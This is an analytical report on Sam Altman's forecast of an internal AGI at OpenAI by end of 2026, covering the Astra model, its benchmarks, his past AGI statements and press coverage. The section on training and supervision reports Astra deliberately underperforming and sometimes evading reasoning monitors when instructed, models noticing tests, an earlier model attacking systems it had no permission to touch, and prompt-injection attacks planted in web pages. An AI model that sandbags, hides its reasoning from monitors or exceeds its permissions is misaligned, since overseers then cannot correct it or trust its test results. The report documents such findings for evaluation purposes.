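On 1 August, almost four weeks before the TIME article, OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal version of Astra had found them. The problems had been open for at least a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Three of them are fairly easy to describe:

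- **Sphere packing.** How tightly can equal balls fit together in a space with many dimensions? Astra lowered the known upper limit. This was the first improvement of its kind since 1978, as Harvey noted in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (2026).
- **Non-sofic groups.** Groups are the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate it as closely as you like. Nobody knew whether every group was sofic, and Astra constructed one that isn't.
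- **Triangle Ramsey numbers.** Join every pair of points in a set with a colored line. With two colors, six points are enough to force a triangle of a single color, and with three colors it takes 17. Astra proved that this number grows faster than exponentially as you add colors.

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Astra produced the mathematical arguments, and people turned them into manuscripts with its help. Astra then translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The published proofs never use "sorry", the word that lets a writer skip a step in Lean. The results are therefore correct, but it is still uncertain how often Astra can produce such results.

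OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took this to mean up to $2,000 for each of the ten, though it sounds like a total. Even $20,000 would be very little for ten such results. Willison also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had failed to solve. If Astra had attempted 2,000 problems at $2,000 each, the total cost would have been $4 million and the success rate 0.5%.

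When Altman said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent things that matter, he was thus partly describing what it had already done. Astra may not have been the first, because in May an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in geometry. Mathematicians had built on the disproof by August. OpenAI didn't say whether that model was an early version of Astra.

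More results came with the launch. Astra helped prove that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers at most 186 apart. The best proven bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240.

### From the hacking warning to GPT-6.2

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards against the model's hacking ability. It had concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of ability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, although Astra wasn't involved in the breach.

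On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to which it had given that rating. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

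Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%, though Sol reached 11.5% when OpenAI loosened a limit on the number of steps. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials run by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of a well-protected operating system.

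OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first for a limited set of organizations. The launch version refused advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a sample attack to demonstrate a flaw. By the following week, Astra was available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. On 29 September, OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

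*Path to Astra* also reports that OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement-learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, two days after TIME published the forecast and with 125 days left in the year. OpenAI announced another restart of its most advanced training on 23 October, so the run may have stopped again in between. Even so, the August restart made Altman's deadline more plausible than a first restart in October would have.

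### How OpenAI trained and supervised Astra

Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at its Stargate site in Texas. How much computing the training took also depends on how long the chips ran and how efficiently OpenAI used them.

Other AI models helped train Astra and monitor it. One of them, GPT-Red, is an automated attacker that plants malicious instructions in material Astra reads, such as web pages. OpenAI trained Astra to ignore these instructions and finish its task. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, puts Astra's resistance to such attacks at 99.79%, up from 96.23%. When OpenAI staff use Astra with tools, automated monitors check its actions and written reasoning, and alert people who can stop the work.

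These monitors are less effective on Astra than on Sol, because Astra is better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told it to do badly on a test deliberately, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade them when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found these problems mostly by instructing Astra to evade the monitors, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did. But tests can only measure what a model can do if the model tries, so if a successor could hide its abilities even better, OpenAI would find it harder to tell how close that successor was to AGI.

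OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach, in which it gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked something they had no permission to touch. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. One reason is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

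### Benchmarks and rankings

The launch post compares Astra with Sol and with models from Anthropic and Google. The table shows some of the results alongside the best score the post lists for any of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar video games (ARC-AGI-3) | 99.9% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 90.2% |
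| Scientific work on a computer (Terminal-Bench Science) | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% |
| Computer work in many professions (Agents' Last Exam) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Multistep office work (AutomationBench) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Expert-written questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

The 90.2% for mathematics comes from a later copy of OpenAI's post; the original gave 87.8%. Each score is the best a model achieved across all effort settings, so a customer using a cheaper setting may get worse results.

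Astra's most striking jump is on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness with two settings changed, but says the changes don't specifically target this test. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said Astra needed fewer actions than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of levels and called it the best model the foundation had tested. This is good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules, at least in small games where it can try things and see what happens.

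The results for office work are more modest. Astra scored 41% on AutomationBench, more than double Sol's score. The test is deliberately hard, so a low score doesn't mean that Astra would fail at most ordinary office tasks. The tables in the launch post compare Astra only with other AI models, so they don't show whether it outperforms office workers.

OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model, but in OpenAI's own table it trails three Claude models on the Intelligence Index, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis compiles from a range of tests. Astra was only 0.3 points ahead of Sol. It evidently made very large gains on some tests and hardly any on others. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and found Astra strong in science.

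### Did Altman mean Astra?

Altman most likely meant a successor to Astra, or a larger system built around it. He called the year-end system internal when OpenAI was about to sell Astra. eWeek reported that he believed Astra's ability to generate new knowledge could bring OpenAI closer to AGI, which would be an odd way to describe a model he already considered AGI. He would also have had no reason to mention the end of the year if Astra had been enough, because the forecast would have come true almost at once.

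OpenAI's other work also suggests a successor to Astra. The large training run was for future versions of Astra. In September, OpenAI wrote that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how liquids and gases flow. It didn't name the model, which could have been a version of Astra or something newer.

The launch made the distinction less clear, because OpenAI said there that Astra itself likely marked the onset of AGI, according to Franzen. But OpenAI said this a week after the TIME article, at an event meant to promote Astra, so it is weak evidence of what Altman meant in August.

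Astra could still be part of the system he had in mind, for example if OpenAI ran thousands of Astra agents together in a harness that it doesn't sell.

GPT-6.2 Astra is another possibility, since OpenAI must have had it internally before releasing it in November. But if Altman would call GPT-6.2 Astra AGI, he would probably have to call Claude Fable 5.2 AGI too, since it ranked higher.

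## Altman's earlier statements about when AGI would come

Altman spoke publicly about the arrival of AGI for years before the TIME interview. His earlier statements help show what he means by "AGI" and how much weight to give his dates. The table lists the main statements, and its last column shows where each stood on 5 December 2026.

| When and where | What he said | What AGI meant | Date named | Outcome so far |
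|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, Reddit | "AGI has been achieved internally" | Not specified | Already | A joke, as he soon admitted |
| November 2024, Y Combinator video | Answered "AGI" when asked what excited him about 2025 | Not specified | 2025, by implication | Wrong, if it was a forecast |
| November 2024, 20VC podcast | In five years, people will say the AGI moment "came and went" | A moment that passes quickly | By late 2029 | Deadline not reached |
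| December 2024, DealBook Summit | AGI will come "sooner than most people in the world think" and "matter much less" | A stage well before superintelligence | None | Too vague to score |
| January 2025, his blog | OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI" | "As we have traditionally understood it" | None | No deadline to check |
| January 2025, Bloomberg Businessweek | AGI will probably come during Donald Trump's term | AI that can do what very skilled people do in important jobs | By 20 January 2029 | Deadline not reached |
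| August 2025, GPT-5 briefing and CNBC | AGI will come with continuous learning, but is "not a super-useful term" | AI that keeps learning | None | No deadline to check |
| September 2025, Die Welt | He'd be "very surprised" not to see "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030 | The quotation doesn't mention AGI | By 2030 | Arguably true since August 2026 |
| December 2025, Big Technology podcast | "AGI kinda went whooshing by" | "We never defined that" | Already | A proposal about words |
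| February 2026, Forbes | "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | Not specified | Already, or nearly | He took it back within days |
| February 2026, TreeHacks | Current sophomores will "graduate into a world with AGI in it" | Not specified | About June 2028 | Deadline not reached |
| February 2026, New Delhi | AGI feels "pretty close at this point" | Not specified | None | Too vague to score |
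| July 2026, Relentless podcast | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | A gradual change, already under way | Already | Depends on the definition |
| July 2026, Invest Like the Best podcast | AGI is very close | Needs continuous learning and complex physical work | None | Too vague to score |
| August 2026, TIME | OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI | His own judgment | 31 December 2026 | Deadline not reached |

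### Remarks that nobody can test

Altman's Reddit comment that AGI "has been achieved internally" was a joke about a rumor. An anonymous Twitter account called Jimmy Apples had made the claim on 18 September 2023, and Altman repeated it a week later, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. DailyAI reported that he then edited his comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment". Some later accounts take the joke seriously. For example, Goldman (2025) lists it among the signs of Altman's earlier confidence in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, and mistakenly describes it as a tweet from 2024.

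Altman's December 2025 remark that AGI had gone "whooshing by" was a suggestion about how to use the term. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he proposed that everyone say "okay, fine, we built AGIs" and move on to superintelligence. Two months earlier, he had said that OpenAI had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones, so by "AGIs" he presumably meant products that were already publicly available.

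Altman sounded most like he was claiming to have built AGI in Richard Nieva's 2026 Forbes profile, *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future*, where he said that OpenAI "basically" had AGI or was very close to it. A few days later, he told Nieva that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He added that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one, as quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. The correction is more useful than the original claim because it gives some idea of how much research he thought was left.

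Nadella disagreed with the original claim. "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI," he said, according to Blockchain.News' *Latest Analysis* (2026). Both men had a financial interest in the answer because the contract between their companies still depended on it.

Altman's remark about the singularity came out on 25 July 2026, three days before the interview in which he said that AGI was very close but not quite here. The singularity is usually expected to come after AGI. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularized the term, expected human-level AI around 2029 and the merger of people with computers around 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that Kurzweil meant an unmistakable break, while Altman thinks the change can begin while daily life still seems normal. ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* instead describes the singularity as the point at which AI can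 improve itself. Altman's remark could be true of a gradual singularity even if neither of the other two kinds has begun.

Scholars at the University of Sydney objected that a model does nothing between prompts, has no body or needs, and has to be given its memories from outside. The memory limitation matters for AGI because a worker who can't learn on the job is at a disadvantage in most occupations. A lack of needs seems irrelevant, at least under the charter's definition, since a system could do the accounts without wanting anything.

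### Whether the date moved nearer

Before the TIME interview, Altman gave a date by which he expected AGI on three occasions, not counting the remark about 2025. In November 2024, he imagined on 20VC what people would be saying in five years, once AGI had arrived, as Windows Central reported. In January 2025, he told Bloomberg Businessweek that AGI would probably come during Trump's term. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) quotes his promise to sophomores at TreeHacks, a student programming competition, on 14 February 2026 that AGI would arrive by the time they graduated, which would normally be in June 2028.

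The latest date he allowed for was therefore 60 months away in November 2024, 48 months away in January 2025, 28 months away in February 2026 and 4 months away in August 2026. If he had stuck to a single date, the gap would have shrunk by one month per month. Instead, it shrank by about two months per month up to February 2026, and by almost four after that.

These figures probably overstate how much he changed his mind. Each of the first three dates was an outer limit, and an AGI in December 2026 would fall within all three. He may have picked the date to suit the audience, since students think in terms of graduation. But he told Forbes that same month that AGI needed a lot of breakthroughs, which he would have had little reason to say if he expected it within the year. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) also reports him saying in New Delhi, later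 in February, that progress was faster than he had expected, which suggests that his expectations did change.

The TIME forecast is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier view that AGI needed these breakthroughs. The forecast came less than seven months after the Forbes profile, and its deadline was less than 11 months after the profile. Either OpenAI made many of the breakthroughs unusually fast, or Altman no longer thought that AGI needed them all. The first is possible, given how much the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell after February. Altman also seems to have expected more architectural progress. In a comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, someone who heard Altman at TreeHacks quotes him as betting on a design that would improve on transformers, the basis of current language models, as much as transformers improved on what came before. That sounds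 like a big breakthrough, but Altman was answering a question about undervalued research, not about what AGI required.

Altman's defenders can say that he hasn't repeatedly missed deadlines, because he named a near date only in 2026. The possible exception is his November 2024 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator. The host asked what he was excited about in 2025, and Altman answered AGI, then added that he was more excited about having a child. Robb, in *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us*, treated this as a prediction for 2025, and Goldman did much the same.

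Altman's one-word answer is weak evidence that he expected AGI in 2025, since he could naturally have been excited about progress toward it without expecting it to be finished that year. In January 2025, when rumors spread that OpenAI already had AGI, he wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he also told fans to cut their expectations by a factor of 100. But he had let a striking headline about 2025 circulate for two months, and he must have known how people would interpret his answer.

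Altman has also made dated predictions about things other than AGI. In September 2025, he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if there weren't models by 2030 that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents this as a date for AI surpassing human intelligence, which is a much stronger claim. A model that solved a single problem no person could solve would fit the quoted words. Astra arguably met that standard in August 2026 with its solutions to ten open problems.

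In February 2026, Altman said that data centers could hold more than half of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028, according to Fortune (2026). He prefaced the forecast with "if we are right", and intellectual capacity has no unit of measurement, so it would be hard to show that he was wrong even in 2029.

### Whether the bar moved lower

Alex Heath, who later reported the TIME forecast, argued in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* in December 2024 that OpenAI's leaders now used "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. OpenAI had once said AGI could "elevate humanity", but at the DealBook Summit Altman predicted that the world would go on mostly the same for the first couple of years after AGI, and that a long period of further progress would separate AGI from superintelligence.

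This shows that Altman was promising less from AGI, but not necessarily that he would call a weaker system AGI. He attributed the delay to "inertia in society", and the charter's definition doesn't specify how fast a system has to change the economy. A system could outperform most lawyers in 2027 and still have few clients in 2029 because courts were slow to accept it. Altman also told the summit that many of the safety concerns didn't arise at the AGI stage. His 2015 essay had already described the threat as superhuman machine intelligence.

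Altman seems to have raised the level of invention he expects of AGI. In the Die Welt interview, he said that AI making scientific discoveries that humans couldn't make on their own would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence". Eleven months later, he called a model that invents things that matter "AGI-like". The second ability is a little weaker, since people might have invented the same things eventually, but it is close to what he had earlier associated with superintelligence.

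Altman also raised his standard for superintelligence. On the Big Technology podcast in December 2025, he suggested that a superintelligence should be a better US president, chief executive or head of a large laboratory than any person, even one helped by AI. That standard is far more demanding than making a discovery that people couldn't make alone.

Altman thinks critics now hold AGI to a higher standard than they used to. In the July 2026 episode of Invest Like the Best, he said that if people at OpenAI in 2019 had seen the models of 2026, they would have called them AGI, according to a Chinese account by 龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Some people would have, as a few did even with the chatbots of 2023. But OpenAI's charter already required a high degree of autonomy in 2019, and in October 2026 the company's agents still couldn't finish most day-long research tasks without human help. Research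 is harder than most work, so this doesn't prove that the models fell short of the charter's definition, but someone applying it in 2019 would have had good reason to hesitate before calling them AGI.

The "whooshing by" remark is the clearest case of Altman lowering the bar for AGI. In October 2025, he still used the charter's definition of AGI, though he called the concept fuzzy, according to technova234's *From AI workslop to AGI run billion dollar companies* (2025). Two months later he said "we never defined that" and offered to count existing systems as AGI. OpenAI had published a definition in its charter, which was on its website throughout. He may have meant that the field had never agreed on a definition, which is true.

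Continuous learning is the requirement for AGI that Altman has returned to most clearly. A model normally stops learning when its training ends, unlike a new employee, who keeps getting better at the job. At the GPT-5 briefing in August 2025, Altman said that AGI would arrive when AI could learn continuously. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* notes that its author had never heard him mention this gap. In July 2026, according to 龙, Altman found it hard to name things that GPT-5.6 couldn't do, but he said it couldn't learn continuously in real time or carry out complex physical tasks by itself.

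If he still regarded both as requirements in August, the TIME forecast would be very hard to meet. In the July interview, he expected robotics to have its equivalent of ChatGPT's launch in two to three years, when ordinary people could give a robot an instruction and watch it do the task. That would be between mid-2028 and mid-2029, long after December 2026. So either he dropped physical work from what he means by AGI within a month, or in July he considered it an improvement to AGI but not a requirement. The second seems more likely, because the interview was a casual conversation and OpenAI hardly builds robots. If so, readers can't simply combine his remarks and treat the result as his definition.

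He has therefore both raised and lowered his standard for AGI. That is less damning than steadily lowering it to match whatever OpenAI had just built, but it still makes the TIME forecast harder to check. He has at different times emphasized skilled jobs, continuous learning, physical tasks and invention, so he can find at least one standard that an impressive new system meets. He wouldn't have to be dishonest to do this, because people who work closely with a system tend to judge it by what surprised them most recently.

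### Whether his interests explain the changes

Heath pointed out in 2024 that a lower bar for AGI was convenient for OpenAI, because declaring AGI would let it out of its arrangement with Microsoft, while declaring superintelligence wouldn't. The timing of Altman's later statements fits this only partly. He made his boldest remarks about having AGI in December 2025 and February 2026, while the contract still depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. But he took back the February remark, and he named his nearest date four months after the companies removed that condition.

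Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, suspected a different motive. He told Goldman that OpenAI called AGI a useless term to avoid regulation, and that it was smarter "to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". If that was the plan, Altman abandoned it within months, when he began talking about AGI in public again. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 had just disappointed many people, and a chief executive has little to gain from discussing AGI the week a new model does that.

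Attracting investors remains the motive that is hardest to rule out. Noor Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, thought Altman's January 2025 blog post sounded like another OpenAI pitch for investment in AGI. But the post gave no date for AGI, and two weeks later he told people to expect far less. Anyone who thinks his motive was purely commercial would also have to explain why he told Forbes that breakthroughs were still missing. Perhaps the best reading is that he habitually talks up AGI, then corrects himself when people take him literally. The TIME forecast would fit the first part of that pattern, but this time he gave a date.

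### How his checkable forecasts turned out

Altman has also made forecasts about AI that don't depend on the meaning of AGI, and those are easier to grade.

Altman's forecasts about what models could do have held up fairly well. In a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", as Fortune (2025) reported. An OpenAI model did so in May 2026 when it disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, and GPT-6 Astra did so again in August. In October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he said that GPT-5 showed glimmers of doing new science and that GPT-6 might really do it. GPT-6 Astra has since done new science, at least in mathematics. These forecasts were far from obvious to people outside the AI companies when he made them.

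He has been less accurate about how quickly AI would change businesses. In *Reflections*, the post about knowing how to build AGI, Altman (2025) also predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. Even in OpenAI's research organization, agents were still doing less than one workday of work for each human workday in May 2026, so he was probably at least a year early.

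The Ledger had settled only five forecasts by mid-August 2026, and four were wrong, including one each by Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It deliberately tracks the most prominent predictions, which are probably less reliable than typical ones. Altman's miss therefore doesn't make him unusually bad at forecasting.

Altman said he had expected AI to reshape the software industry quickly after GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the podcaster David Senra. He said he had overestimated how fast companies and people change their habits. Even with Codex available, he himself still opened his email, copied and pasted text and kept a to-do list much as he had for twenty years. The interview came out on 23 August 2026, three days before the TIME article.

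The TIME forecast is about a system that OpenAI builds for itself, so it depends on technical progress, which Altman has predicted fairly well, and not on customers changing their habits. That is a reason to take it more seriously than his forecast about agents in the workforce. However, there are few forecasts to judge him by, and he hedged the successful ones with words like "likely". Those were also about one ability, scientific discovery, while AGI requires a system to be good at many things.

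## How the statement was reported and criticised

TIME left Altman's forecast out of its headline and subtitle, and some other outlets also gave it little prominence. iPhone in Canada led with OpenAI's missteps and its escaped agents. *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, drew five main points from the TIME article the next day, and the December date wasn't among them. The term AGI appeared only in "personal AGI", a name for OpenAI's wider plans for chips, data centers, portable devices, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

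Other outlets made the forecast their main story. Altman had said that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI, but most of these outlets left out at least one of these qualifications.

### How the wording changed

Ledge.ai's Japanese headline of 30 August kept almost all of Altman's qualifications. It described an expectation, included the word "internal" and put quotation marks around "can be called AGI", though that phrase sounds slightly more objective than Altman's "I would call". The article topped the site's list of most-read stories, so the careful headline evidently didn't put readers off. The Decoder's headline was also careful, noting that the forecast depended on Altman's own definition.

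钛媒体 published *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by the end of the year") in China on 6 September. The headline omits "internal" and presents Altman's personal judgment as a claim by the company. The article's summary includes "internal", but combines it with a verb that Chinese companies normally use for launching products. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI was about to put an AGI on the market.

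The headline of ZN.ua's Ukrainian article, *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, put OpenAI "one step" from general AI, but Altman didn't describe what was left as a single step. The article's summary for search engines reported only that the company "may" create an internal system at the level of AGI, which was weaker than Altman's wording.

The technology site Geeky Gadgets, whose headline and opening lines appear in AInauten News' *OpenAI Plans to Release Astra AGI System by the End Of 2026* (2026), changed Altman's statement the most. It reported the internal system as a release, and Altman's expectation as a "plan" and a "confirmation" of OpenAI's timeline. It also put Astra at the center of the plan, probably because it had merged the news that OpenAI was about to release Astra with the separate news that Altman expected a system he would call AGI by December.

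This version could mislead readers about whether the forecast came true. Because Astra came out on 3 September, some might think the forecast had come true almost four months early. Readers waiting for OpenAI to sell something called AGI would think Altman had been wrong, even if OpenAI had exactly the internal system he expected.

AInauten News, which summarizes other outlets' stories, copied the sentence about OpenAI's "confirmation" from Geeky Gadgets, its only listed source. The sentence appears seven times on AInauten's page, under headings such as "Key Points" and "Why it matters". Someone who saw the claim on both sites might mistake them for two independent reports.

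MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI applications, described the forecast correctly on its blog. But it credited Altman with the idea that people will look back on this period as the time AGI arrived, which seems to be Brockman's remark. The mix-up makes Altman look less consistent than he was, because he appears to expect AGI by December while suggesting that it might already be here.

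Outlets also defined AGI differently. eWeek gave the definition in OpenAI's charter. When Astra launched, The Next Web (2026) wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Both definitions come from OpenAI, but readers of different articles could disagree about whether Altman was right without realizing that they were applying different tests.

### What anyone could check

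It isn't clear whether any fact-checking organization examined the forecast, and most would have had little to rate. PolitiFact, an American fact-checker, looks for a verifiable fact behind a statement and doesn't rate opinions. Altman's forecast was an opinion about the future when he made it in August, and even after the deadline, whether it came true will partly be a matter of opinion about what "AGI" means.

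A journalist can still ask an outside expert whether a forecast is plausible. In July, when Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived, Quiroz-Gutierrez consulted an expert for Fortune. That claim was easier to assess because it was about the present, and the expert could compare it with a known event, the Hugging Face breach. An expert assessing the end-of-year AGI forecast in August would have had to judge a system that might not have existed yet.

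The forecast contains several claims, which call for different evidence.

| Claim | What would settle it | When outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|
| Altman made the forecast | The TIME article | Since 26 August |
| He believed it | Messages or internal plans from that summer | Perhaps never, unless a court discloses them |
| OpenAI has an internal system he would call AGI | His own statement, mainly | By 31 December, if he chooses to comment |
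| That system meets the charter's definition | Trials across many kinds of paid work | Probably well after the deadline |

Court records can be very revealing, but they take time to become public. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 about its return on OpenAI became public in 2026. With a similar delay, the evidence about what Altman believed would become public around 2029.

### Altman as judge of his own forecast

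In a short comment on the Geeky Gadgets story, AInauten News objected that because AGI has no shared definition, "OpenAI gets to decide when OpenAI has won."

This criticism is fair, and the problem exists even if Altman is completely honest. Most people would lean toward judging a borderline system in the way that made them right, probably without noticing.

The public may have only OpenAI's verdict on whether an internal system is AGI. OpenAI's defenders could point out that the company doesn't ask anyone to accept its verdict. The Next Web reported that at the launch of Astra, Brockman left it to readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI. But people can use Astra and make up their own minds, which they couldn't do with an internal system.

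They could also argue that OpenAI doesn't always overrate its models. According to 爱范儿, the company admitted that before the Hugging Face breach it already had a warning tool that monitored its models' reasoning, but hadn't turned it on because it had underestimated what the models could do. This is only slightly reassuring, because underestimating the models also spared the company some precautions at the time. Outsiders would like to see OpenAI reach a conclusion about its models that goes against its own interests. Its decision in August to delay Astra over the model's hacking ability is a better example of that.

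Altman could have avoided most of this criticism by naming a test in advance. For instance, he might have said he wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could run the accounts of ten small companies for three months without help. Even people who disputed the test could then have agreed on whether the system passed it.

### The argument from commercial motive

OpenAI was preparing for a stock listing and had fallen behind Anthropic in both revenue and valuation, which gave critics an obvious commercial explanation for the forecast. 钛媒体 gave its article a subtitle about the contest for capital behind OpenAI's model. ZN.ua reported the forecast alongside executive departures, security problems and the loss of OpenAI's lead. Siegler wrote on the day of Astra's launch that AGI had become a marketing term, and joked that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one. He was writing about the launch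 rather than the December date, but his point applies at least as well to a forecast, which is easier to make than a product. Al-Sibai had already made the same argument about Altman's January 2025 blog post.

A motive makes a forecast weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that OpenAI is really on course for AGI by December. If it is on course, Altman would say so 90% of the time. If it isn't, he would still say so 60% of the time, because of the investors. After hearing the forecast, you should put the chance at

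(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%.

If Altman had nothing to gain and had only a 10% chance of making the forecast if it were false, the same calculation would give 79%. His motive removes most of the forecast's value as evidence. But even if he were equally likely to make the forecast whether or not it was true, the probability would stay at 30%. Critics who argue for a lower probability need another reason, such as the poor results of OpenAI's agents on long tasks.

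Altman could be defended on the grounds that he has put safety ahead of business. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), published almost three weeks after the TIME article, reports him as saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. If he means it, he is willing to give up some revenue. But he could be careful about how fast OpenAI builds and releases models and still make overly optimistic forecasts.

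The planned listing also gave Altman a reason to be careful about what he said. American law restricts how companies promote themselves around a share offering. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's listing. This raised concerns about those rules, and Google added the interview to its prospectus. OpenAI might not list until 2027, though, so the TIME interview may have been too early to worry the company's lawyers.

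Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" only days before Astra's launch, according to AInauten News' *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. It seems more likely that he is tired of arguing about the word but keeps using it anyway than that he was admitting he uses it to sell OpenAI, as a critic could claim, since someone trying to sell investors on AGI would hardly tell them it was irrelevant. The remark does make his forecast less informative, because if he thinks the label is irrelevant, he has less reason to be strict about what he applies it to.

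AInauten News called the forecast marketing "with a possible core of substance" and sensibly advised companies to follow what AI systems can do instead of what they are called. It also said that a concrete date would help businesses plan, which is less convincing because they can't plan around a system that OpenAI doesn't release.

### Whether outsiders could inspect the system

Latent Space normally avoids predictions about AGI because it considers them "ill defined and unaccountable". A prediction about an internal system is even less accountable, because OpenAI has good reasons to refuse outsiders access, including the risk that they would publish embarrassing failures.

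The same issue of Latent Space's newsletter mentions that Google DeepMind had announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations. These take place in a secure environment that hides the model's weights from the testers, so they can't copy the model, and hides the test questions from the company, so it can't train the model on them. If OpenAI agreed to something similar, outsiders could test its best internal system without the company having to release it.

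The testers would still need OpenAI to submit its best system, including its harness, and they would have trouble telling if it had submitted a weaker one. But such methods do weaken the excuse that an internal system can't be checked at all.

### Who found the date credible

Latent Space also took the forecast more seriously than its usual policy would suggest, judging that ignoring the date would be a worse mistake than discussing it. It ended its comment with "Start the clock." Its main reason was that OpenAI seemed to be on schedule, since Pachocki was already describing Astra as the AI research intern planned for September. Meeting that target on time is some evidence that OpenAI can predict its own progress, but the evidence would be stronger if someone outside the company had assessed the result.

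Some researchers at other laboratories had given dates well before Altman's interview. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That is almost the same date as Altman's, though the standard sounds more demanding. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which would make December 2026 early but not absurd.

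These forecasts show that Altman's date wasn't unusual among people who build advanced AI. But they are weaker support than they seem, because Anthropic and DeepMind also gain when people believe that AGI is near, and all three laboratories draw on much of the same published research. Khoja doesn't lead an AI company, but he gave even odds of a near-perfect score on the ten-ability test by the end of 2028, two years after Altman's deadline.

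## Whether OpenAI has declared AGI since the interview

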